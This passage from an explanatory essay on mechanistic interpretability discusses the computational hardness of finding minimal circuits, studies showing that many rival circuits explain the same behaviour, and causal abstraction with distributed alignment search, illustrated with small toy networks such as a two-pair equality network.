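A quasi-minimal circuit for one input is also easy to find. This is a faithful circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues call that neuron the breaking point. The output is right with no neurons removed and wrong with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one. The binary search from the previous section finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons.

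Suppose the order of removal in the friendship network begins with Eli, the Dee–Eli friendship, Dee, the Cal–Dee friendship and Ana. Removing the first two, three or four gives the right output, but removing all five gives the wrong one. The search therefore returns the eight-neuron circuit for Ana, Ben and Cal, with Ana as the breaking point. No smaller circuit exists.

If the order begins with Ana and Ben, the search does much worse. Removing Ana alone leaves three active friendships, but removing Ben as well leaves two. The search therefore returns everything except Ana, a circuit of 11 neurons in which Ben is the breaking point. Without Ana, the two neurons for her friendships with Ben and Cal can never become active. Researchers can choose a better order by using gradients to estimate which neurons matter, but this doesn't guarantee a small circuit.

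The 11-neuron circuit still has some uses. It reproduces the output without the rest of the network, and the researcher knows one neuron that it needs. But removing a circuit's breaking point may not break the network. Removing Ben from the whole network changes nothing, because Ana's friendship with Cal makes up the third.

A similar search exists for patching. It finds a set of neurons that, when patched, produces the desired output on every listed input. It also identifies one neuron in the set that is necessary, because leaving only that neuron unpatched spoils the output on at least one of those inputs. This could be enough for someone who wants to steer the network in a few known situations and doesn't mind patching more neurons than necessary.

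For a single input, a researcher can also find a locally minimal circuit efficiently, because the exhaustive algorithm from the previous section needs a number of tests that grows only with the square of the number of neurons. Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. A subset-minimal circuit is an intermediate case, in which the researcher can't remove any neuron or group of neurons without making the circuit unfaithful. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding one within a size limit is NP-complete. Without a limit, they prove only that counting such circuits is hard, and they leave open how hard it is to find one.

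This gap matters because many people call an explanation minimal if it contains nothing superfluous, whatever its size. The paper's proofs don't show that such a circuit is hard to find for a single input. It is also an open question whether a quasi-minimal circuit for every possible input is easy to find.

### Why pruned circuits fail on new inputs

Circuits often match a network on a test dataset and then fail on other inputs, which researchers call an interpretability illusion. Adolfi and colleagues think their results help to explain it. ACDC, which prunes one connection at a time, runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve NP-hard problems in general. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which reproduce the behaviour on the tested inputs and stop working when the researcher removes a particular part. These are easy to mistake for better circuits, but they can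 contain many useless parts, and nothing guarantees how they behave on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues add that this could explain why results vary so much between tasks and settings.

The explanation accounts well for the useless parts. In the friendship network, changing only the order of removal can change the result from 8 neurons to 11. The explanation accounts less well for failures on new inputs, because even a circuit found by a perfect search can fail on them.

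*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example that removes inputs instead of neurons. A program that recognises handwritten digits receives each image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. The smallest set of blocks that preserves every prediction has 11 blocks for 510 test images, but 15 for all 4.3 billion possible inputs. The 11-block set therefore fails on some other inputs, even though it is the smallest for the test images. A circuit search that checks only a dataset has the same weakness, however good it is at finding small circuits.

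### From the theorems to trained networks

These theorems may not matter much in practice, because they concern the worst case and real networks aren't trained to encode puzzles about friends.

For some problems, the worst case is a poor guide to how hard most cases are. *Graph isomorphism* is the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same pattern of connections. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) notes that computers can solve it quickly for almost all pairs, although no fast method is known for the worst ones. Similarly, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that a type of neural network can be hard to train on some task even if it learns most tasks efficiently.

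Training is an even closer comparison. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Blum and Rivest about networks with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Deciding whether any weights would make such a network classify a list of examples correctly is NP-complete, yet people routinely train far larger networks.

But this comparison is only partly reassuring. An engineer who can't train a network can add neurons and try again, and can use any weights that work, while a researcher has to explain the network as it is. Failed training is also easier to notice, because the network keeps making mistakes, whereas a researcher whose search misses a smaller circuit may never find out.

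Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find. They defend worst-case analysis as the right place to start while so little is known, because it shows which problems researchers can solve without further assumptions. They also think the evidence so far counts against such a structure, since existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

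I find that evidence weak, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem. In the exclusive-or network, the exhaustive algorithm stopped at five parts when one was enough, although there were only 64 sets to try. There is also some evidence on the other side from small image networks, where Hadad and colleagues sometimes found that a simple greedy search had reached the smallest possible size. To find out whether this is typical of larger networks, researchers would need more cases where they know the size of the smallest circuit.

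Adolfi and colleagues argue more convincingly that researchers should identify any helpful structure and design methods around it. Simas used such structure in the digit program. Checking whether one input can safely be removed is coNP-complete in general, but this program is a decision tree, so its branches divide the possible inputs into groups that each receive one prediction. By comparing these groups, Simas could check this for all 4.3 billion possible inputs without running the program on each one. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for circuits in large language models.

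Another option is to use solvers for satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Because the local circuit problem is also NP-complete, a computer can quickly translate it into such a formula. Current solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables, according to *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025). But the formula has to describe the network's arithmetic, and a single multiplication can take dozens of variables. GPT-2 small has more than 100 million weights, so its formula could need billions of variables. The global problem is harder still, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that this kind of translation is not available for it.

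Fast methods for language models exist, but they come with weaker guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents one whose running time grows only polynomially with the number and size of the locations it examines. This limits how long the search takes, but not how much larger its circuit can be than the smallest one. The theorems are consistent with such methods existing, and even with their often finding the smallest circuit.

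The theorems also define components and matching outputs differently from everyday circuit research. Language models contain multi-layer perceptrons, so Adolfi and colleagues expect the results to be relevant to searches among the neurons in those layers, but they haven't proved the same for searches among attention heads. The theorems require a circuit to give exactly the same output as the network, while most researchers accept a small difference. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying whether allowing this difference makes the problem easier.

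Redundancy might make circuits easier to find. If all five people in the example were friends with one another, any three of them would give a circuit of eight neurons, and a researcher would easily find one. But there would be ten such circuits. Adolfi and colleagues warn that redundancy may make interpretation harder, because the researcher then has several competing explanations of the same behaviour.

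## Checking whether other circuits explain the behaviour equally well

More than one explanation can remain after researchers have removed everything superfluous, so minimality alone may not identify the true one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with two neurons in which this happens.

In a simple network, neurons A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a researcher sets either neuron to zero, the other still produces the right output. Both one-neuron circuits are cardinally minimal, since a circuit with no neurons would always output 0. A and B are also identical, so the researcher can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation.

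Another kind of experiment can distinguish between the circuits. Suppose the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result, so the evidence favours the larger explanation.

### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

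Méloux and colleagues trained networks and searched them for competing explanations. One network, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, had learned to compute exclusive or. They ran every possible circuit in it by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

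They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for exclusive or and looking for neurons that carried out the steps. To test a match, they patched the neurons and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed every test, with 159 perfect matches between their steps and the network's neurons.

In a second network of the same size, one neuron can be read as two different logic gates. Its activity is high when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are 1. To read it as a gate, a researcher has to choose a cutoff between "off" and "on". With a cutoff of −0.003 the neuron computes "not both", and with a cutoff of 0.321 it computes "neither". Both readings fit into consistent explanations of the whole network.

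Some rivals differ much less than this. Two of the algorithms that fit the second network use the same neuron, one for "both" and the other for "not both", which only swaps the labels. The number of matching algorithms therefore overstates the number of real disagreements.

Even so, the number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The figures for the circuit search are too low, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks.

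Choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. One of the 12 sparsest circuits in the second network had 24 different interpretations, so a researcher who chose that circuit would still not know what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

### Rivals inside language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can list every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026) did this for three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. One of the questions was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar. Yavuz patched 12 chosen neurons, giving them the activity they had when the model read the simpler question of who the main character is. The model's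 preferred answer changed to Simba. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. In one model, patching as few as four of them was enough to change the answer to the Lion King question. Across the three models, patching the whole group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results. The rest of each model may contain further alternatives.

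Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits by repeating their search with a penalty for reusing connections from the circuit they had already found. In GPT-2, they found two circuits for completing a sentence with the right name, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each scored the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, with all the model's other connections set to zero. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

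### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Two circuits with different connections may work in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads a random series of words, then the first few of them again, and has to continue the series. If it has read "A B C D" and later reads "A B C", it should write "D".

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the models' training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, in each condition, which produced 75 circuits.

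Most of the variation between circuits came from running the search again on fresh examples. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared only 39% of their combined connections on average, compared with 37% for circuits from different bands. The circuits had looked specialised at first because, in the larger models, those for rare words had more connections than those for common words, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands.

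Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections shared by all five conditions and added the ones they had classed as specific to a single band. The added connections raised accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on that band, whereas specialised connections would be expected to help mainly with words from their own band.

Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million weights. Those that appeared in all five kept only 67% of the circuits' accuracy in the 160-million-weight model and 14% in the largest.

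The size of such a gap depends on how researchers run the test. Suppose an attention head sends its output to two later components, J and K, and the circuit includes only the connection to J. An edge-level test keeps that connection and gives K a value from a contrasting input. A source-level test keeps both connections, so K receives its normal value even though its connection to the head isn't in the circuit. In the largest model, the strict core was right 12% of the time in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test. Many circuit studies use source-level tests, which can make an incomplete circuit look faithful.

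Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules, to check that their methods could detect a real difference. The first word of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

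The copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were right 92% of the time on more common ones, but circuits found on common words were right only 72% of the time on rarer ones. Someone who needs an explanation that covers rare words therefore can't rely on a circuit found on common ones. The researchers attributed the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. A smaller set of tests, in which the models chose between "is" and "are", gave broadly similar results without this imbalance in circuit size.

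### Whether two analysts would file the same statement

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documents describing the system's general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether circuits could supply this evidence. If they can, two competent analysts who study the same model with the same software should file compatible statements.

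Mahale went back to GPT-2 small and the name task and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, including how to ablate the other components, how to measure the circuit's success and how to score each connection. Every option came from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required standard. A fixed program turned each of these circuits into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how widely the contributions were spread.

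Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the settings, was that the computation happened mainly in early layers and was widely spread. The next, at 28%, was that a few components in late layers did the computation. Mahale also wrote a version for people affected by a decision, about which part of the input mattered. The coarsest form of this version had only two possible answers, and pairs of settings still disagreed 39.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random coin flips.

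Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. About 60% of the statements describe circuits with either 10 connections or 10,000, and a circuit of 10,000 connections can easily contain one of 10. Comparing only circuits of equal size cut the disagreement to 27.5%, while holding the measure of success constant, the most influential of the seven choices, cut it only to 59.4%.

Size also distorts the comparison with circuits made of randomly chosen connections.

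| Circuits compared | Disagreement among discovered circuits | Disagreement among random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Equal size, statement about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

At equal size, the discovered circuits agree more often than random ones, so they carry information about the model. Random circuits seem more consistent in the first row only because a large circuit involves every component, so all large circuits lead to the same statement.

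Mahale proposes a test for regulatory filings. The analyst lists every defensible setting, runs them all and reports how many support the statement. To pass, the most common statement must come from at least 80% of the settings, or 90% or 95% under stricter versions. For GPT-2, the most common statement came from 41% of the settings, and even the coarsest two-way statement reached 73%. These figures cover one model and one task. Mahale planned to replicate the work on a Pythia model but had not done so when the paper appeared.

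### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that structurally different circuits do the same thing, but Mahale concludes that they do not. The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Copying circuits | Name-task circuits |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | How common the words were | Seven analysis settings |
| Search method | Mainly ACDC with the same settings for each model | Several methods that estimate effects from gradients |
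| Quality of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's accuracy, above 70 million weights | Average accuracy between 51% and 95%, depending on size |
| Main measure | Accuracy on another condition's examples | Whether two circuits are right on the same examples |

Mahale found that two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of the sentences. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

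That result is hard to interpret because many of the circuits barely did the task. At the size where they were right 51% of the time, they did hardly better than guessing between two names. We wouldn't expect such circuits to agree, so their disagreement doesn't show that good circuits work differently. At the size where accuracy was 95%, pairs agreed on 92% of sentences, close to the 90% or so we'd expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Those circuits made different mistakes but usually gave the same right answer.

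The copying study has a similar weakness. In the models above 70 million weights, its circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But their average accuracy was 88% to 96%, so circuits with unrelated mistakes would have agreed on about 79% to 92%. The study's better evidence is that connections from one band helped with the others.

The choice of task probably doesn't explain the conflict. Chen and colleagues used the name task and found two circuits that overlapped by only 4% but were both right on every sentence, so circuits with little overlap can still give the same answers. The conflict more likely arose because Mahale's settings often produced poor circuits.

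However, two circuits that give the same answers don't necessarily share a mechanism. Neurons A and B in the two-neuron network always give the same answer by separate routes. The control experiment with two rules could detect routes that fail on each other's examples, but its tests would miss two routes that both work on every example. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways. Some differences between circuits may also reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that circuits found on one variant of a task can be unfaithful on another.

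### Three ways to respond

How researchers should handle rival explanations depends partly on whether they are realists about mechanisms. Realists believe that a network carries out a particular computation whether or not anyone can identify it.

The most permissive response is to accept several explanations as long as each serves its purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but predict the same motions. In the two-neuron network, either A or B is enough for someone who wants a smaller copy, but not for someone who wants to disable the output. If the purpose is to support a regulatory filing, having several explanations is a problem because another analyst might file a different one.

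A realist can accept this as a working method but would still want to inquire further. Some rival explanations turn out to be compatible. A and B are both real parts of a redundant mechanism, and it would be a mistake to present either as the whole. The neuron that can be read as computing "not both" or "neither" may really track how many of its inputs are 1, and both readings would then be simplifications of that fact. When two explanations do conflict, a realist has to say that at least one is wrong.

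A more cautious response is to report only what the rival circuits share. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs select, which worked well for copying. But keeping only the parts that every rival circuit contains can discard too much. Circuits A and B have no parts in common, so this would leave nothing to report.

In the name task, the 11 connections that all 20 of Chen and colleagues' circuits shared were enough to choose the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them were enough 87% of the time. Yet removing any one of those three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. The three connections also run through an attention head that Wang and colleagues found lowers the right name's lead in normal use, so they may not show how the model usually succeeds.

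A shared core may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task but looked much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to the task but less consistent across its examples. A realist can therefore treat a shared core as evidence about the mechanism, but not as a complete description of it.

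*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates. Its title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found apparent brain responses to the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that interpretability needs checks against such false positives, because its methods can find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

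The paper runs such a check on BERT, an older language model. Simple classifiers could use the activity in any of its layers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 copies with random weights, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies. The classifiers' success was therefore not good evidence of anything BERT had learned. A check like this can take little compute, since 20 random copies are enough to reach the usual 5% level of significance.

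Researchers can use random networks to expose a false discovery, but not to choose between two explanations that both fit. For that case, the paper recommends stating which questions the explanation must answer, which forms it may take and how error is measured, then reporting every explanation that does equally well. For the two-neuron network, researchers should initially report that either neuron is enough. If some candidate explanation predicts every result exactly, further experiments can only shorten the list. A related weakness is that swapping in equivalent examples can change the circuit a search finds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees of stability to address this.

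A realist can accept this response more fully than the other responses. The paper takes a pragmatic view and denies that a network has a single correct explanation, but its method doesn't depend on that. Anyone who believes in one true mechanism still needs evidence that singles it out, and a list of the surviving candidates shows how much the evidence has narrowed the possibilities. Finding experiments that would shorten the list is hard. In the two-neuron network it was obvious which neurons to set to 1, but in a large network some backup pathways may work only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

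## Replacing a circuit with a simpler causal model

A researcher can sometimes avoid choosing between rival circuits by using a coarser description that covers them all. In the two-neuron network, A and B both copy the input and either can turn the output on, so a researcher can treat them as a single unit that is on whenever A or B is on. This description also predicts the results of the experiments that ruled out the one-neuron circuits, because setting either neuron to 1 turns the unit on.

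A coarse description of a network can sound plausible even if it has nothing to do with how the network works. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing a simpler causal model by intervening on the network. The model is an abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts what happens.

Finding information in the network's activity isn't enough to show that the network represents it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word.

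### Intervening and translating in either order

A causal model M = (V, F) consists of a set of variables, V, and a set of mechanisms, F, which are rules for computing each variable from the others. The two-neuron network is a causal model, L (for "low-level"), with four variables: the input X, the neurons A and B, and the output Y.

An intervention i replaces one or more mechanisms with fixed values, as when a researcher holds A at 1 regardless of the input. Run(M, i) is the list of every variable's value when the model M runs under i.

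The simpler, high-level model, H, has three variables, X, Z and Y. Z copies X, and Y copies Z. To compare the two models, a researcher needs two maps. The alignment map, τ, turns each state of L into a state of H. Here τ leaves X and Y as they are and sets Z to 1 if A or B is 1. The other map, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H.

Suppose the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1. There are two ways to work out what H should look like afterwards:

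1. Intervene, then translate. In L, A is 1, B is 0 and Y is 1. Translating this state gives Z = 1 and Y = 1.
2. Translate, then intervene. "Set A to 1" becomes "set Z to 1", because Z is 1 whenever A is. Running H with that change also gives Z = 1 and Y = 1.

H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers, running L under i and then applying τ gives the same result as running H under ω(i). In symbols, τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

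Some interventions on the neurons have no equivalent in H. Setting A to 0 doesn't determine Z, because Z will still be 1 if B is 1. H therefore makes no prediction about that experiment, although it does predict what happens when the researcher sets both neurons to 0.

Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) introduced exact transformations between causal models in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Their definition covers models that involve chance, and it requires the detailed and coarse models to give the same probabilities for the coarse variables under corresponding interventions. They offered no rule for choosing among a system's exact transformations and denied that any model is the "correct" one. A researcher can use their condition to check whether a coarse model is accurate, but the choice between accurate models depends on the question the researcher wants to answer.

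An exact transformation can still be hard to interpret. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, τ may mix the network's variables so thoroughly that we learn little about how the network works. Beckers and Halpern had already dealt with this problem in 2019 by defining constructive abstraction, which requires that each variable in H can be computed from its own group of variables in L alone, and that the groups do not overlap. Some variables in L may belong to no group.

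In symbols, Π(Z) is the group that belongs to Z, and π is the function that computes Z from that group. In the two-neuron network, Π(Z) = {A, B}, and π(A, B) is 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the τ and ω built from such groups and functions make H an exact transformation of L.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such alignment combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Merging values turns "scarlet" and "crimson" into "red" in the pigeon example, so a researcher can use it to make a cause proportional to its effect. They also extend the theory to interventions that alter a mechanism instead of replacing it with a fixed value. Researchers need this extension for trained networks because the same neurons often carry several pieces of information.

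### A network that compares two pairs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) work through an example based on a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects match. They match if each pair consists of two identical objects, or if each consists of two different ones. For example, a pair of squares matches a pair of circles, and a square with a circle matches a star with a triangle, but a pair of squares does not match a star with a triangle.

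A simple model of the task has three gates. B1 is 1 if the items in the first pair are the same and 0 if they differ, and B2 does this for the second pair. C is 1, meaning "match", if B1 and B2 are equal.

The network has four inputs, x1 to x4, two layers of four neurons, and one output. Every neuron replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. In the first layer, one neuron computes x1 − x2 and another computes x2 − x1. At most one of them is above zero, and together they add up to the size of the difference between x1 and x2. Call this a, so a = |x1 − x2|. The other two neurons do the same for the second pair, giving b = |x3 − x4|. The second layer computes a − b, b − a, a and b. The output is then

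y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

An output of 0 means "match", and anything above 0 means "no match". (A version of the paper prints the weights of 0.99 without the minus sign, but the example doesn't work without it, and the formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger version of the network includes it.)

In the original example, the gates accept only 0 and 1. The table also includes other numbers, on the assumption that the first two gates can compare any two numbers.

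| x1, x2, x3, x4 | a | b | y | Network | Three gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | match | match |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no match | no match |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | match | match |
| 7, 3, 5, 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | no match | no match |
| 7, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | match | match |
| 300, 0, 1, 0 | 300 | 1 | 1.01 | no match | match |

The alignment map assigns the first two neurons of the first layer to B1 and the other two to B2. B1 is 1 if its two neurons have equal activity, which normally happens only when both are zero. C is 1 if y is 0. The four neurons in the second layer do not belong to any group.

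A researcher also has to patch the network, because agreement on the outputs would not show that it computes the three gates' intermediate steps. Suppose the network is processing 7, 3, 5, 5 and its answer is "no match". The researcher keeps these inputs but replaces the activity of B1's two neurons with their activity from a run in which the first pair was 2, 2. Both neurons drop to zero, so a becomes 0, y becomes 0, and the answer changes to "match". In the three-gate model, the same patch changes B1 from 0 to 1. B2 is already 1, so C becomes 1, which also means "match".

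If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, a researcher can check every such test by hand. Each pair of first-layer neurons can take the values (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), which gives nine combinations for the two pairs. The network's output matches that of the three gates in all nine, so the abstraction is exact for these inputs.

A constructive abstraction covers only activity that some input can produce. Suppose a researcher sets both of B1's neurons to 1 on the input 1, 1, 0, 0. Their activity is equal, so someone applying the map carelessly would set B1 to 1 and predict "match". But a is now 2, y is 0.02, and the network's answer is "no match". The abstraction doesn't cover this state because no input makes both neurons active.

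### When the abstraction is only approximate

In the table's last row, both pairs differ, so they match. The network gets this wrong because one difference is so much larger than the other. Suppose a is larger than b and b is above zero. Before ReLU, the output is

(a − b) − 0.99(a + b) = 0.01a − 1.99b,

which is positive whenever a is more than 199 times b. The same happens with a and b swapped.

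Changing the weight moves the limit but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 0.999 instead of 0.99, the network fails when one difference is more than 1,999 times the other. With a weight of exactly 1, the output is never above zero, so the network's answer is always "match".

Whether the three-gate model is exact therefore depends on which inputs it must cover. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 100, neither difference can be more than 100 times the other, unless one of them is zero, and the model is always right. If the inputs can be any numbers, the model is only an approximation.

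Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction by how close the two sides of the equation are. A researcher must choose how to measure closeness, which interventions to test, how often to test each, and how to combine the results into one score. The simpler model passes if its score is above a chosen cutoff.

Suppose each pair is identical half of the time and otherwise consists of two random numbers between 0 and 1. Both pairs then differ a quarter of the time, and in about 0.7% of those cases one difference is more than 199 times the other, so the three-gate model would be right about 99.8% of the time. But an earlier definition by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern uses the largest error instead of an average. If we count any wrong answer as the largest possible error, a single failure gives the three-gate model the worst possible score.

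For a user who compares ordinary measurements, 99.8% may be enough. Someone defending the network against an attacker should care about the largest error, since the attacker can choose the input 300, 0, 1, 0. The journal version of the theory, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, leaves the choice of measure to the user for the same reason. For safety, an explanation may have to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input, while errors matter less on others.

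### Finding the variables in a trained network

Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights of their small network by hand, so each variable had its own neurons. Trained networks are rarely organized this way. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they couldn't find separate groups of neurons that corresponded to B1 and B2.

Suppose a layer stores two facts. u is 1 if the first pair is the same and 0 otherwise, and v is the same for the second pair. The layer has two neurons, p and q, whose activity can be negative, and each depends on both facts:

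p = 0.8u − 0.6v
q = 0.6u + 0.8v

If both pairs are the same, p is 0.2 and q is 1.4. If both are different, p and q are 0. Suppose a researcher wants to change the first fact from "same" to "different" and leave the second alone. Patching only p from the second case gives p = 0 and q = 1.4, which corresponds to u = 0.84 and v = 1.12. The patch has altered both facts and put the layer in a state that never occurs in normal use.

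The solution is to rotate the layer's coordinates. Turning the p and q axes by about 37 degrees lines them up with u and v, where u = 0.8p + 0.6q and v = 0.8q − 0.6p. The researcher can then replace u with 0, keep v at 1, and turn the axes back. This sets the neurons to p = −0.6 and q = 0.8, which is how the layer represents "different, same".

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one by training:

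1. The researcher proposes a simpler causal model and chooses a layer, a variable and a number of directions in that layer to hold the variable.
2. A computer takes two inputs, rotates the layer's activity on both, copies the chosen directions from one to the other, and rotates back.
3. The network finishes its calculation from the patched activity, and the computer compares the output with the simpler model's prediction for the same swap.
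4. The computer adjusts the rotation to bring the outputs closer to the predictions, and repeats the process on other pairs of inputs. The network's own weights never change.

With this method, researchers only had to rotate the activity of one hidden layer to show that the three-gate model is an abstraction of the trained network after all. The researcher still has to propose the simpler model, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard method also requires a manual search for the right number of directions.

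The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patching tests in which the network's output matches the simpler model's prediction. If every test patched activations from an input back into a run on that same input, nothing would change inside the network, and the accuracy would only measure how often the two models give the same answer in normal use.

The measure checks only the output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that it ignores the simpler model's variables, its mechanisms and the connections between them. In the equality task, "same, same" and "different, different" both lead to "match". If a patch should have produced "same, same" but put the network in the state for "different, different", the measure would still count the test as a success.

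### What the scores mean in language models

According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that distributed alignment search also works on large language models. Later researchers have used it to test specific hypotheses. For example, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests whether models that compare quantities represent the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units as separate variables, and reports that both differences affect the models' decisions.

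Sutter and colleagues found that an alignment can score highly even when the model isn't carrying out the proposed algorithm. They tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with the right name. Instead of limiting the alignment map to a rotation, they let it be a much more flexible function that could also bend and stretch the activity. With such maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing and so can't have been carrying out an algorithm for choosing names. In small networks with random weights, flexible maps scored above 80% on the equality task.

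Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an unlimited map can fit any algorithm to any network. A high score is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher also limits the map. However, as the Pythia models were trained, simpler maps became enough for a perfect score.

A map can also fit only the inputs that the researcher used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard recommend asking whether the abstraction predicts behaviour on new inputs. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps, a class that includes rotations, and found variables that helped predict how models would behave on variations of a task. For example, if the task is to say whether a price lies between two limits, one variation gives the price in Turkish lira.

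### What a circuit leaves out and what a causal model leaves out

The small equality network has eight neurons between its inputs and its output. If the inputs are only 0 and 1, the cardinally minimal circuit has six of them. The two second-layer neurons that pass on a and b can be removed, because |a − b| is already 0 when the pairs match and 1 when they do not. Each of the other six is needed to detect some mismatch.

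With other numbers, those two neurons matter. On 7, 3, 5, 6, the full network's answer is "match", but the six-neuron circuit outputs 3, which means "no match". For inputs of any size, the smallest faithful circuit is the whole network. The three-gate model stays the same size when the scope grows but is no longer exact.

The two explanations also leave things out in different ways. A circuit has to work with the omitted neurons switched off. The three-gate model can omit the whole second layer, even though switching that layer off would make the network answer "match" every time, because the layer keeps running during every test. The layer helps carry out the rule that C is 1 when B1 and B2 are equal, and the model includes this rule without describing how the network carries it out.

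These differences affect what somebody can do with each explanation.

| Purpose | Circuit | Three-gate model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer on ordinary inputs | Yes, by running eight neurons | Yes, by comparing two pairs |
| Predict the mistake on 300, 0, 1, 0 | Yes | No, since it has no sizes |
| Make the network treat the first pair as the same | Shows the neurons but not what their activity means | Yes, by setting both of B1's neurons to zero |
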